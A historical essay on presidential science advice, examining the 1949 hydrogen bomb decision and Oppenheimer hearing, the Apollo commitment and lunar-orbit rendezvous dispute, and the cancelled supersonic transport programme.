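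Eight members met for three days at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. The others heard from a diplomat, two physicists and the military chiefs. The chiefs' chairman, General Omar Bradley, told them the weapon's main value would be "psychological".

### The October report

In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) declined to give odds for any particular design, but believed that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The members warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be needed to find a workable design or to establish that none existed. They could not estimate the cost and were unsure whether the Super would destroy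 a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs.

No member would endorse the project. Six argued in a majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced" because using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" in a minority annex. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

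The committee made some attempt to separate its technical and moral judgements. In his covering letter, Oppenheimer describes the annexes as attached to the report but not part of it. But in the technical section, the committee also objects to "exterminating civilian populations", and attributes its members' opposition largely to technical matters. In their annex, the majority base their case on the danger to mankind, then add that it is "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". That is consistent with odds a little better than even, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether the members' technical doubts had led to their moral objection or the other way round.

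Oppenheimer's change of mind strengthens that suspicion. On 21 October he wrote to Conant that he was unsure whether "the miserable thing" would work, but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. Nine days later he signed the majority annex. Nobody had produced a new calculation in the meantime, and Oppenheimer later credited Conant's firm stand for the change.

Mixing the technical and moral judgements made each easier to dismiss. Supporters of the weapon could accept the favourable odds as the expert finding, treat the moral argument as outside the experts' competence, and suspect that any technical doubt was really a moral objection. The committee could have sent two documents, one setting out the odds, the known defects of Teller's design and the calculations most likely to expose them, and the other arguing against building any such weapon. If it had just left out the moral argument,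 its estimate of better than even odds would have looked like a recommendation to proceed.

### The rival advice

Teller told his Los Alamos colleagues that they must either develop the Super as early as possible or "be able to say with reasonable confidence that the Super is not feasible". This was a good argument for research, whether or not one supported the weapon. He added that "our situation will be hopeless" if the Soviets demonstrated one first.

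Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez took a similar warning to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. They said the Soviet Union might already be ahead, citing its leading expert on light elements and its every incentive to try. They were also promoting a large new reactor that would make tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen the Super seemed to need, so Lawrence's laboratory stood to gain a major project.

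The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman the memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb* on 9 November 1949. In it, the five commissioners agreed that the bomb had a better than even chance of success and would take at least three years to develop, but they split three to two against developing it. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, pointed out that the president could reverse a refusal more easily than an order to go ahead at full speed.

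Lewis Strauss, one of the two dissenters, made his case in a *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He too put the odds at better than even, but he advised developing the weapon as fast as possible. He thought the Soviets could build it and that "a government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds. He proposed that the commission advise on feasibility, materials and timing, the Defense Department on military value, and the State Department on diplomacy, though he also gave his own opinion that the weapon could be critically useful against large armies.

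The two sides therefore disagreed little about whether anyone could build the bomb. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the commissioners had the committee's report and were probably repeating its estimate of the odds.

They disagreed much more about whether the weapon was worth having. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" and thought military considerations "decisively outweigh" any moral objection. Eight days earlier, the Pentagon official who dealt with the commission had admitted that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they would use the weapon.

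DuBridge had tried to work out the value of the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. A bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys only about a hundred times the area, because area grows with the two-thirds power of energy. He thought that thirty atomic bombs would do as much damage to any realistic target as one Super. A Super would use materials that could make about eight atomic bombs, and would take extra time and effort, so he concluded that it would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources.

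### Truman's decision

Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson wanted the bomb, Lilienthal opposed it, and Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer but could not see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, at only their second meeting, they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Truman approved the recommendation that day in a seven-minute meeting. Rigden's complaint that Truman listened only to enthusiasts is a little harsh, since Lilienthal was the commission's chairman. But Truman had already said that a paper from the Joint Chiefs "made a lot of sense".

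In a letter catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), Truman instructed Lilienthal to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including this one. The statement did not reveal that feasibility was still in question.

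The recommendation Truman approved warned that he must consider whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions", as quoted in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategic review he ordered the same day. Acheson had wanted to advise him explicitly to put off any decision on production, but dropped the point when Johnson objected.

The delay lasted less than six weeks. On 1 February Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and attended the 1946 conference, had spied for the Soviet Union. Partly because of this, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production on 10 March, before scientists knew whether they could build the weapon. Galison and Bernstein write that the order virtually committed the United States to mass production if the bomb proved possible.

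In 1941 Roosevelt had allowed research while reserving the decision on factories. These stages were harder to separate for the Super, because only a full test could prove that it worked, and the Joint Chiefs estimated that developing one weapon to test would cost $100 million to $200 million. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had called "feasible" a weasel word in 1945, since "only by building something do you actually finally determine feasibility". But building one device to test was still different from preparing to make many. Less than three weeks after the production order, Bradbury cabled Washington that the project needed "scientific rather than engineering assistance". He wanted the government to tell scientists generally about "the real state of affairs", but Truman had forbidden any official disclosure without his approval.

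### The first design fails

During 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the reaction in Teller's design would probably die out. Ulam had no moral objection to working on the Super, so the result did not depend on the weapon's opponents. By September most of the advisory committee doubted that the bomb would work soon, or at all. Teller argued that better data might improve the prospects, but he had no new idea.

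Estimates of how many ordinary bombs would have to be given up for each hydrogen bomb also rose. In November Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman, told Congress's joint committee that the number might be 100 or 150, whereas DuBridge had put it at eight a year earlier. Around the end of 1950 a ten-man panel under Oppenheimer concluded that the Super was unlikely to be ready within five years. Its members included Alvarez and three generals who usually supported the weapon. Alvarez later claimed that he had not understood the report.

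These doubts were well founded, but the 1949 report had made them easy to distrust. In February 1951 Strauss complained in a draft memorandum that men who had first opposed the Super on moral grounds were now latching on to scientific ones. He compared relying on them to giving an army to a commander who did not want to fight.

In March 1951, Teller and Ulam proposed a different design that removed many of the obstacles. Oppenheimer supported it warmly at a meeting in Princeton that June, by Teller's account, and later called the idea "technically sweet". The committee soon judged that the design could well lead to a test within a year. The United States exploded a device the size of a house on 1 November 1952, and in March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry.

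### Were the advisers wrong?

The 1949 report did well as a technical forecast. It gave better than even odds of a weapon within five years, and one that an aircraft could carry existed in less than four and a half. The panel's forecast at the end of 1950 used much better calculations but proved wrong within months. In 1949 the members had considered the chance that somebody would find a workable design, including one nobody had yet thought of. A year later the panel seems to have given too much weight to the failure of the only design it had.

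The committee was also right to be wary of the design in front of it, because an all-out effort in October 1949 would have pursued a bomb that did not work. But this does not vindicate its recommendation, since the majority wanted to renounce the weapon whether or not anyone found a better design. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he could hardly imagine the report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned by 1951. That is awkward for the moral argument, because a cheaper and more certain weapon of mass killing is more dangerous. One answer is that a workable design also made a Soviet bomb more likely. The physicist Hans Bethe had opposed the Super but had always said he might help if the Soviets seemed likely to get it first, and he joined the work after the new idea appeared.

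It is harder to say whether Truman's early commitment produced the successful design. Bethe argued in 1952 that the design came from an unpredictable inspiration, which more money and staff would not have brought sooner. Teller thought it followed naturally from earlier work and that a larger effort would have found it years earlier. Both positions were convenient, since Bethe was defending the pace of work at Los Alamos and Teller was complaining about it.

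The disagreement matters for staged commitment, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Under that approach, the 1950 calculations would have been a good reason to stop, only months before the idea that made the weapon possible. But the idea came from two theorists, who did not need production plants to develop it. Truman could have kept paying for theory and postponed the preparations for production, which would have preserved most of the chance of success at much lower cost. He would have lost time if the idea had come early.

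Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the United States might have missed an opportunity to prevent the race. The summary of his 1975 Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, calls the committee's opposition "basically correct". The strongest evidence for York's view is that the Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, twenty months after the United States tested one that an aircraft could carry. The United States had also tested an ordinary atomic bomb in 1952 with about forty times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. A delay would probably not have left the country helpless, as Teller had feared it would. But the Soviet Union had begun its own urgent programme at about the same time as the American one, so there is little reason to think it would have held back if the United States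 had.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

The campaign against the advisers began before the first test. In spring 1952 several scientists who had supported the Super wrote to Truman urging him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the committee, and Teller privately told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would leave. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge expire that summer. Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission a year later, in 1953. That November, a former aide to McMahon accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

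At the security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer was questioned about why he had opposed the Super and whether he had kept obstructing it after Truman's decision. His left-wing past also counted against him. All eight hostile witnesses had supported the Super in 1949, but five other scientists who had supported it testified for him, and a sixth sent a letter affirming his loyalty. Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands that he "understood better, and therefore trust more". At the end of June the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, which ended his access to the secrets he had advised on.

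Oppenheimer had given his advice at the commission's request, in secret and through the proper channel. Five years later it was used as evidence in an inquiry into his loyalty. Nobody knows how many scientists softened their advice afterwards, but some officials welcomed that kind of caution. When the Fuchs case became public in 1950, Strauss told the FBI's director that it would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". Many physicists shunned Teller after he testified against Oppenheimer, but he kept his access to presidents.

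## The Moon landing, 1960 to 1962

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The job fell to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the civilian space agency founded in 1958. By then NASA had sent one astronaut into space, on a fifteen-minute flight, and had not decided how to get anyone to the Moon. But its engineers had been studying the journey for two years, mostly without encouragement from the White House.

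### NASA's plans before Kennedy

In May 1959 a committee of NASA engineers under Harry Goett met to choose a long-range goal for human spaceflight. According to NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959), members felt they should not "get bogged down with justifying the need for man in space" and should assume that need. They could not agree whether to aim for a flight around the Moon or a landing. George Low, who ran human spaceflight at headquarters, wanted a landing, partly because it would "be easier to sell". The committee agreed with him in June, before its members had worked out whether a landing was possible. NASA's long-range plan that December put a landing some time after 1970.

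In 1960 NASA hired Convair, General Electric and Martin, for $250,000 each, to study a spacecraft that could fly around the Moon. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, reports in its chapter "Portents for Apollo" that all three spent far more. Martin put almost 300 people on the study and spent about $3 million. The companies presumably hoped to win the contract to build the spacecraft, so none had much reason to find it impractical. They also had reason to please NASA. When its engineers complained in March 1961 that nobody had proposed the capsule shape they preferred, the companies hurriedly produced versions of it. Their reports arrived in early May, too late to contribute much to the advice Kennedy received.

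The only outside review came from PSAC, the president's science committee. Eisenhower had learned of NASA's plans through a budget request and wanted them examined. A PSAC panel under Donald Hornig, a chemist at Brown University, reported in December 1960. According to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, the panel estimated that Apollo, then a plan for flights in Earth orbit and around the Moon, would cost $8 billion, and that a landing would add $26 billion to $38 billion. The panel wrote that the motives for sending people included "emotional compulsions and national aspirations", which nobody could discuss on technical grounds. It separated technical questions from political ones more cleanly than the hydrogen bomb's advisers had in 1949. When someone reminded Eisenhower that Queen Isabella had paid for Columbus's voyages, he replied that he was "not about to hock his jewels". He left Apollo out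 of his last budget.

Low had meanwhile formed a small NASA group to plan a landing. In its report of 7 February 1961, the group concluded that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for safe flights to the Moon. It expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, at an average cost of $700 million a year for ten years.

The group listed two serious unknowns: how people would cope with long periods of weightlessness, and how to protect them from radiation. As far as the group knew, no one had been weightless for longer than about a minute. If astronauts needed artificial gravity or thick shielding, the spacecraft would be much heavier and need a much larger rocket. But the group had matched each unknown to planned flights and experiments that should settle it before NASA built the spacecraft.

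The plan let NASA commit in stages. NASA could approve each part separately, and as late as 1965 it could still have chosen to build a space station first, having paid only for design work on the lunar craft. As is usual with in-house studies, the advice was not independent. Everyone in the group worked for NASA, and Low had been campaigning for a landing since 1959.

Kennedy was not yet persuaded. Before the inauguration, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who became Kennedy's science adviser, had led a review that criticised NASA for favouring human spaceflight over science. On 22 March the new head of NASA, James Webb, a lawyer and former budget director, asked Kennedy to restore the money for the Apollo spacecraft. Kennedy agreed to pay for bigger rockets but put off a decision on the spacecraft until the end of the year.

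### After Gagarin

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Two days later, at a meeting between Kennedy and his advisers, NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, said that catching up might take an effort like the Manhattan Project and cost $40 billion. Kennedy said he could decide whether it was worth it when he knew more, and added, "If someone can just tell me how to catch up." The following week an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs, giving Kennedy another reason to want a success.

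On 20 April Kennedy sent a one-page memo to Vice President Lyndon Johnson. He asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, an unmanned landing or a manned one, or whether any other project promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked how much more it would cost, whether people were working 24 hours a day, and what kind of fuel the large rockets should use. Roosevelt had asked Bush in 1941 whether a bomb could be built and at what price, whereas Kennedy asked his advisers to find a project in which the United States could beat the Soviets.

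NASA replied on 22 April. It saw no chance of being first with a space laboratory and thought the Soviet Union could land instruments on the Moon whenever it chose. It thought a flight around the Moon was possible by 1966, with a chance of beating the Russians. It also saw "a chance" of being first to land a man, perhaps in 1967. NASA based this partly on America's greater industrial capacity and partly on a guess that the Soviet Union had no great head start on a landing.

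Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who directed NASA's rocket centre in Alabama, gave Johnson a better argument in a personal letter on 29 April. The Soviet Union's best rocket could put about 6 tonnes into orbit, enough to win a race to any nearer goal. Landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home would take a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had. The Soviet lead in rockets would therefore matter much less if the United States chose a goal that distant. Von Braun rated the chance of winning that race as "excellent" and thought an all-out effort could succeed in 1967 or 1968.

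He also had an interest in the decision, because he would be building the rocket. His letter recommended a powerful new liquid-fuelled booster, the kind his team knew best, and proposed putting on the "back burner" everything in the space programme that didn't serve the main goal. He recognised that other people had interests too, and accused manufacturers of rival solid-fuel rockets of running a publicity campaign.

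Johnson had told Kennedy on 28 April that the United States might be able to reach the Moon first. He then consulted congressional leaders, who were strongly in favour. Over the weekend of 6 and 7 May, just after Alan Shepard became the first American in space, officials from NASA, the Pentagon and the budget office drafted a joint memorandum for Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to sign. They hurried because Johnson was about to leave for Asia.

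Webb and McNamara recommended a landing before the end of the decade. They wrote that such projects might be "marginal or economically unjustified" by scientific, commercial or military standards, and that the purpose was national prestige. They admitted they were uncertain of Soviet plans, but argued that arriving second would still be better than not going. Johnson passed the memorandum on without changes, and Kennedy approved it after his staff quickly reviewed it. Kennedy spoke to Congress only 35 days after sending his own memo.

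### What Kennedy knew on 25 May

When Kennedy spoke, he had a reasonable answer on the physics, a plausible one on the engineering, a target date and a rough cost. He did not have a design for the rocket or the spacecraft, and no one had decided how the two would reach the Moon. His advisers knew very little about the Soviet programme.

NASA had only just begun work on those. On 2 May its associate administrator, Robert Seamans, had asked William Fleming, a headquarters official, to work out in detail how to make an early landing. On the day of the speech Seamans asked a second group, under the engineer Bruce Lundin, to look at alternatives to Fleming's approach. Both groups presented their findings on 10 June, sixteen days after the speech, and Fleming's written report followed on the 16th. Chariots for Apollo's *Committees at Work* judges that neither had made real progress, though Fleming's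 group concluded that a first attempt in 1967 was "not unreasonable" if the whole country made a determined effort.

Almost all the technical advice had come from the people who would do the work. This was partly unavoidable, since few people outside NASA and its contractors had ever designed a large rocket or a capsule. Kennedy had also asked how to win a race, which made it natural to consult the organisations likely to compete in it, and there was very little time. In Logsdon's account, Johnson's review drew on NASA, the Pentagon, members of Congress and a few outsiders whom Johnson trusted, including George Brown, whose Houston construction company was a political ally of Johnson's. There is no sign of a PSAC study.

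PSAC would probably not have called the landing impossible. Its 1960 panel had mainly questioned the cost and the reasons for going, and Wiesner's doubts were similar. Two days after Gagarin's flight, he told Kennedy that it would have been wrong to commit very large sums before setting clear national goals. Kennedy then set a goal for political reasons, which he was better placed to judge than a panel of scientists. NASA's enthusiasts had a strong interest in saying yes, but any failure would have been public and attributed to them, and they turned out to be right about the engineering.

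An outside panel could still have used those five weeks to ask how NASA intended to get to the Moon, and to tell Kennedy that the engineers had several possible methods and had seriously examined only some of them.

### The cost

Estimates of the cost varied more than sixfold. Keith Glennan, who ran NASA under Eisenhower, guessed $15 billion in November 1960 and wanted clearer reasons for going before anyone spent it. Low's group estimated less than half that. Then, on 13 April 1961, the day after Gagarin's flight, Chariots for Apollo reports that Webb told a House committee to expect $20 billion to $40 billion over ten years, even without a crash programme.

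| Estimate | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Glennan, November 1960 | Apollo | $15 billion |
| PSAC panel, December 1960 | Apollo and a landing | $34–46 billion |
| Low's group, February 1961 | A first landing | $7 billion |
| Webb, 13 April 1961 | Apollo over ten years | $20–40 billion |
| NASA, 22 April 1961 | Everything NASA would do in ten years, with a landing in 1967 | $33.7 billion |
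| Outcome, as NASA told Congress in 1973 | The whole Apollo programme, including six landings | $25.4 billion |

Low's estimate covered only the first landing, so the comparison is a little unfair to him, but it was still far too low. The PSAC panel's estimate was too high by between a third and four fifths. The final cost fell within Webb's range. According to an often-told story, Webb's engineers later estimated the landing at $10 billion to $12 billion, and he raised the figure to $20 billion before it reached Congress, calling the difference an "administrator's discount".

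This was better forecasting than it sounds. Engineers' estimates cover the problems they can foresee, and Webb had seen what happened to such estimates when he ran the federal budget office. At a White House meeting in November 1962, Dryden told Kennedy that practically every programme NASA had run had grown in cost "by a factor between two and three". Growth on that scale would raise the engineers' estimate of $10 billion to $12 billion to between $20 billion and $36 billion. The high estimate was also good politics. Congress had agreed to an expensive project from the start, so rising costs did less damage than if NASA had promised a landing for $7 billion.

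NASA allowed for delay in a similar way. Its engineers aimed for 1967, but Kennedy promised only to land within the decade. In October 1962 Webb told him that the chance of meeting any target date set so far ahead was "no better than fifty-fifty", but that the odds of landing within the decade were "excellent". The first landing came in July 1969, more than a year and a half after NASA's target date and five months before Kennedy's deadline.

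### Three ways to the Moon

In 1961 most of NASA's planners assumed that one enormous rocket, called Nova, would send a spacecraft straight to the Moon. The whole craft would land, take off again and fly home. This method, called direct ascent, was the only one Fleming's group considered. The main alternative was Earth-orbit rendezvous, in which several smaller rockets would each carry part of the craft or its fuel into Earth orbit. The crew would set off once the parts had met, and the whole craft would land on the Moon, as in direct ascent.

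Landing the whole craft takes a great deal of fuel. Lundin's group calculated that to bring a 5.7-tonne capsule back to Earth, NASA would have to put 95 tonnes into orbit, send 33 tonnes away from the Earth, and land 14 tonnes on the Moon. At each step the craft must carry the fuel for all the later ones, so a tonne saved on the Moon saves many tonnes at launch.

Lunar-orbit rendezvous uses this by keeping the main ship in orbit around the Moon, with the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home, while a small lander takes part of the crew down and back up. The crew then abandons the lander. Lundin's group thought this might halve the 33 tonnes, but it worried about safety, because two craft would have to find each other a quarter of a million miles from help. When its six members ranked six schemes, Earth-orbit rendezvous with two or three medium-sized rockets came first by a wide margin,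 and lunar-orbit rendezvous came third.

John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, had been promoting lunar-orbit rendezvous for more than a year. In November 1961 he bypassed several managers and wrote Seamans an angry nine-page letter, "somewhat as a voice in the wilderness". He asked, "Do we want to get to the moon or not?" He wrote that committees were "no better than the bias of the men composing them", and complained that NASA's had worked from fixed assumptions, such as a crew of three and a direct landing, and had dismissed his scheme for not fitting them.

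He was just as hard on the schedules. He wrote that somebody had mentioned 1967 as a target, and Fleming's planning charts had then "proved" that NASA could meet it. He thought the charts would have done the same for 1966 if somebody had mentioned that year instead. This is a serious criticism of the main technical study behind the date, although the date was not far off.

Houbolt's own forecast was worse. He promised a landing in March 1966 using a single Saturn C-3, a proposed rocket with two large engines in its first stage. The craft that flew to the Moon in 1969 weighed about 44 tonnes, almost three times what Lundin's group thought a C-3 could send there, and needed a rocket with five of those engines. Houbolt had found the right method but badly underestimated how heavy the spacecraft would become, and the saving from his method mattered more as the weight grew.

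NASA's managers at first wanted to discipline him for ignoring the proper channels. Low told his superior that the message was sound despite its tone. Engineers at the new spacecraft centre in Houston came to agree during early 1962, as they tried to design one vehicle that could both land on the Moon and survive re-entry into Earth's atmosphere. Joseph Shea, a systems engineer at headquarters, ran the comparison from Washington because he expected von Braun's centre to be hostile.

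Von Braun surprised his own staff on 7 June 1962 by recommending lunar-orbit rendezvous. He was arguing against his own interest, because his centre had spent more effort on Earth-orbit rendezvous than on any other method, and that method would have used at least two of the centre's largest rockets for every landing. He said all the methods could work with enough time and money, but this one had the best chance of succeeding within the decade. In return, he asked for an additional unmanned supply craft to be launched on the same large rocket.

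### The science advisers object

Wiesner learned of the choice in early July and, according to Webb, called it "the worst mistake in the world". NASA still announced the choice on 11 July but had to describe it as tentative.

A PSAC panel, again under Hornig, had spent ten days on the question. Its members were divided at first but ended up united against NASA. They thought that lunar-orbit rendezvous put the most dangerous manoeuvres far from the Earth, after days of strain on the crew, and that it was a specialised trick which would contribute little to later space projects. They also found that NASA had unfairly compared a brief visit by two men, using lunar-orbit rendezvous, with longer visits by three men using the other methods. The panel expected Earth-orbit rendezvous to look much better with a two-man crew.

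The panel was closer to an independent review than anything Kennedy had received in 1961, but one member of its staff, Nicholas Golovin, had left NASA unhappily after Shea replaced him. Logsdon thinks Golovin's resentment played some part in the dispute, though it is impossible to know how much.

NASA studied the two-man versions over the summer and did not change its mind. On 11 September, while Kennedy was visiting von Braun's centre, Webb and Wiesner argued about the choice in front of him and within earshot of reporters. In the final comparison it sent Wiesner on 24 October, NASA estimated that lunar-orbit rendezvous had a 40% chance of a successful mission, against 36% for a two-man direct flight and 30% for Earth-orbit rendezvous. It also estimated 0.37 disasters for every success with lunar-orbit rendezvous, and 0.38 with Earth-orbit rendezvous.

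These numbers had little value, as NASA's analysts admitted. In July they had put the figure for Earth-orbit rendezvous at 0.21, and a more detailed calculation in October nearly doubled the estimated danger. They concluded that the differences between methods were about as large as the uncertainty, and that reliability calculations were "not an adequate basis for choosing". The October figures implied about two disasters for every six landings. Six of the seven crews that set out to land did so, and the seventh survived an explosion in the main ship by using the lander as a lifeboat.

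NASA's stronger arguments were practical. Each landing would need one large rocket instead of two, which would save at least a year and 10 to 15% of the cost. Its engineers could also design the lander purely for landing, without having to allow for re-entry. The panel had no good answer to the argument about time, because it was judging the choice partly by its long-term value to the space programme, while Kennedy's goal had a deadline.

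In his covering letter Webb told Wiesner, in effect, to accept the decision or take it to the president. Kennedy, who could not judge the engineering, declined to overrule either man. His national security adviser wrote that Kennedy wanted to "make Webb feel the responsibility for a definite decision" and weigh every opinion first. NASA confirmed its choice on 7 November. Webb later told Kennedy that the matter could not be "conclusively proved before the fact", and that after more than a million hours of study it had depended in the end on the judgement of his best engineers.

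The challenge made NASA compare the methods on fairer terms and put its reasons in writing, though it did not change the result. It caused little delay, because NASA took bids for the lander while the argument continued.

### Choosing the goal before the method

Kennedy publicly committed the country to a Moon landing almost eighteen months before NASA settled on a route. He could do so because engineers knew of several routes, and none seemed to need a scientific discovery. If one had failed, another would probably have worked, though later and at greater cost. Truman, by contrast, committed himself to the hydrogen bomb when the only known design did not work and nobody knew whether a better one existed.

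All the routes also needed a capsule that could survive re-entry from the Moon, information about radiation and the lunar surface, and a very large engine, which Eisenhower had already funded, so NASA could begin on these at once. NASA could keep most of its options open on paper, which was far cheaper than building several kinds of factory, as the Manhattan Project had done to keep its own open.

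Even so, the delay caused problems. In November 1961 Wiesner warned that six months had passed and none of the crucial new hardware had got beyond the study phase. NASA hired a company to build the capsule that same month, and chose the five-engine rocket, later called the Saturn V, soon afterwards, without knowing exactly what either would have to do. Those decisions limited the choice of route. By June 1962 von Braun was arguing that the capsule was unsuitable for landing on the Moon because its crew could not see out properly, and that switching to Nova would mean cancelling contracts and losing about nineteen months. Lunar-orbit rendezvous was probably the best method anyway, but by then it also best fitted what NASA had already ordered.

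Kennedy also gave up the main advantage of Low's plan, which was that the government could decide on each step as the evidence came in. Once he announced a date, stopping would have been a public defeat, whatever NASA learned about radiation or weightlessness. He accepted this because the purpose of the project was prestige, which a tentative commitment to land would not have brought.

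## The supersonic airliner and the end of the President's science committee

In June 1963, two years after promising a Moon landing, President Kennedy committed the government to help pay for a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing one, the Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six. People doubted whether the public would put up with the noise and whether airlines could make money from an SST. Few doubted that American companies could build one, because military aircraft already flew that fast.

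An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, like the bow wave of a boat, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. The boom follows the plane along its whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure it by the sudden rise in air pressure. Kennedy's proposal to Congress limited this rise to 2 pounds per square foot while the plane was accelerating and 1.5 while it was cruising. The plane was to weigh about 160 tonnes. Its engines were to be no louder than those of existing jets, and its operating costs similar to theirs.

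Kennedy had heard the doubts before he committed to the project. Two days before his announcement, he received a memorandum, quoted by Gizmodo, that listed the sonic boom and the cost as the two biggest risks. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) reports that the Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates his proposal used, had found "no economic justification for an SST program". He went ahead mainly because he feared that foreign companies would take over the market. But he told Congress that the government might have to change or end the project if the technical problems proved too hard, the economics were poor or the boom disturbed people too much.

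### How the limits gave way

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months, averaging 1.3 pounds, less than Kennedy's limits. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed for broken glass and plaster. The FAA remained optimistic, and many of its market forecasts still assumed that the plane would fly at supersonic speed over land. Profits therefore depended on the noise, because a plane too loud to cross the United States would have far fewer routes on which to recover its cost.

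Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung backwards in flight, then admitted after another year's work that the machinery was too heavy. The FAA could have accepted a less economical plane or cancelled the project, but it chose to build a bigger and louder plane. The design grew to about 340 tonnes, and the expected sonic boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. One official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The FAA also chose General Electric's engine over a quieter one from Pratt and Whitney.

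The supersonic airliner program was formally a staged commitment, with numerical limits and stated grounds for stopping. The staging failed because the FAA, which wanted the plane, was also allowed to change the limits, and it issued an easier specification each time Boeing missed one.

### The Garwin review

When President Nixon took office in January 1969, he ordered a committee of senior officials to reassess the supersonic airliner. One of its panels thought a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. Another had "a large element of doubt" that the plane could compete with ordinary jets. A third thought that the Concorde itself might not be viable, which weakened the main argument for hurrying.

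Nixon also wanted an independent assessment from his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, the former Caltech president who had helped advise against the hydrogen bomb. According to a later court ruling, *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (Bazelon, 1971), DuBridge convened a panel of outside experts to help him, and Nixon asked to see its report when he learned of it. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member of PSAC, led the panel. His list of papers, on a Federation of American Scientists website, dates the final report to 30 March 1969. The panel advised the government to end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype.

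Garwin later explained his objections publicly to Congress. He said the repeatedly altered plane might not fit existing airfields. He also said its takeoff noise would reach 125 decibels, on a scale adjusted for human hearing. The limit for jumbo jets was 108, and he said the SST would equal fifty of them taking off together at that level. The comparison is correct for sound energy, which increases tenfold with every 10 decibels. But people perceive a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling in loudness, so one SST would have seemed about three times as loud as one jumbo jet at the limit.

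Other critics found similar weaknesses in range and cost. The Department of Transportation multiplied speed by seats and called the SST twice as productive as a Boeing 747. Primack and von Hippel point out that the figure left out the SST's shorter range, its negligible cargo space and the time any airliner spends on the ground. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked at the department, calculated that the SST would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747.

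On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that he would continue the programme because he wanted the United States "to lead the world in air transport". He was entitled to value prestige more than his advisers did, but his officials also misrepresented their advice. William Magruder, who ran the programme, told Congress that the government's scientific advisers saw no likelihood of significant environmental harm. DuBridge wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that Garwin's report was "highly critical". In March 1969 DuBridge had argued against subsidising a plane with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later he told another congressman that he was "a soldier" and would support the president's decision.

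### Congress and the court

Reuss got the papers of the officials' committee released in 1969, but Congress still approved the money by a wide margin. The senators from Washington state, where Boeing was based, controlled committees whose favours other members needed. The politics changed in 1970. William Shurcliff, a physicist who had campaigned against the sonic boom in his spare time since 1967, had built a league of about 4,000 members. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed the subsidy. Russell Train, the chairman of Nixon's own environmental council, warned Congress about airport noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere.

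After DuBridge mentioned Garwin's report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He discussed the aircraft without revealing what he had told the president. In 1970 the House approved funding for the aircraft by 176 votes to 172, but that December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Both chambers ended the project in the spring of 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion. Primack and von Hippel think that Congress mainly wanted the money for other things, and that expert testimony settled the matter.

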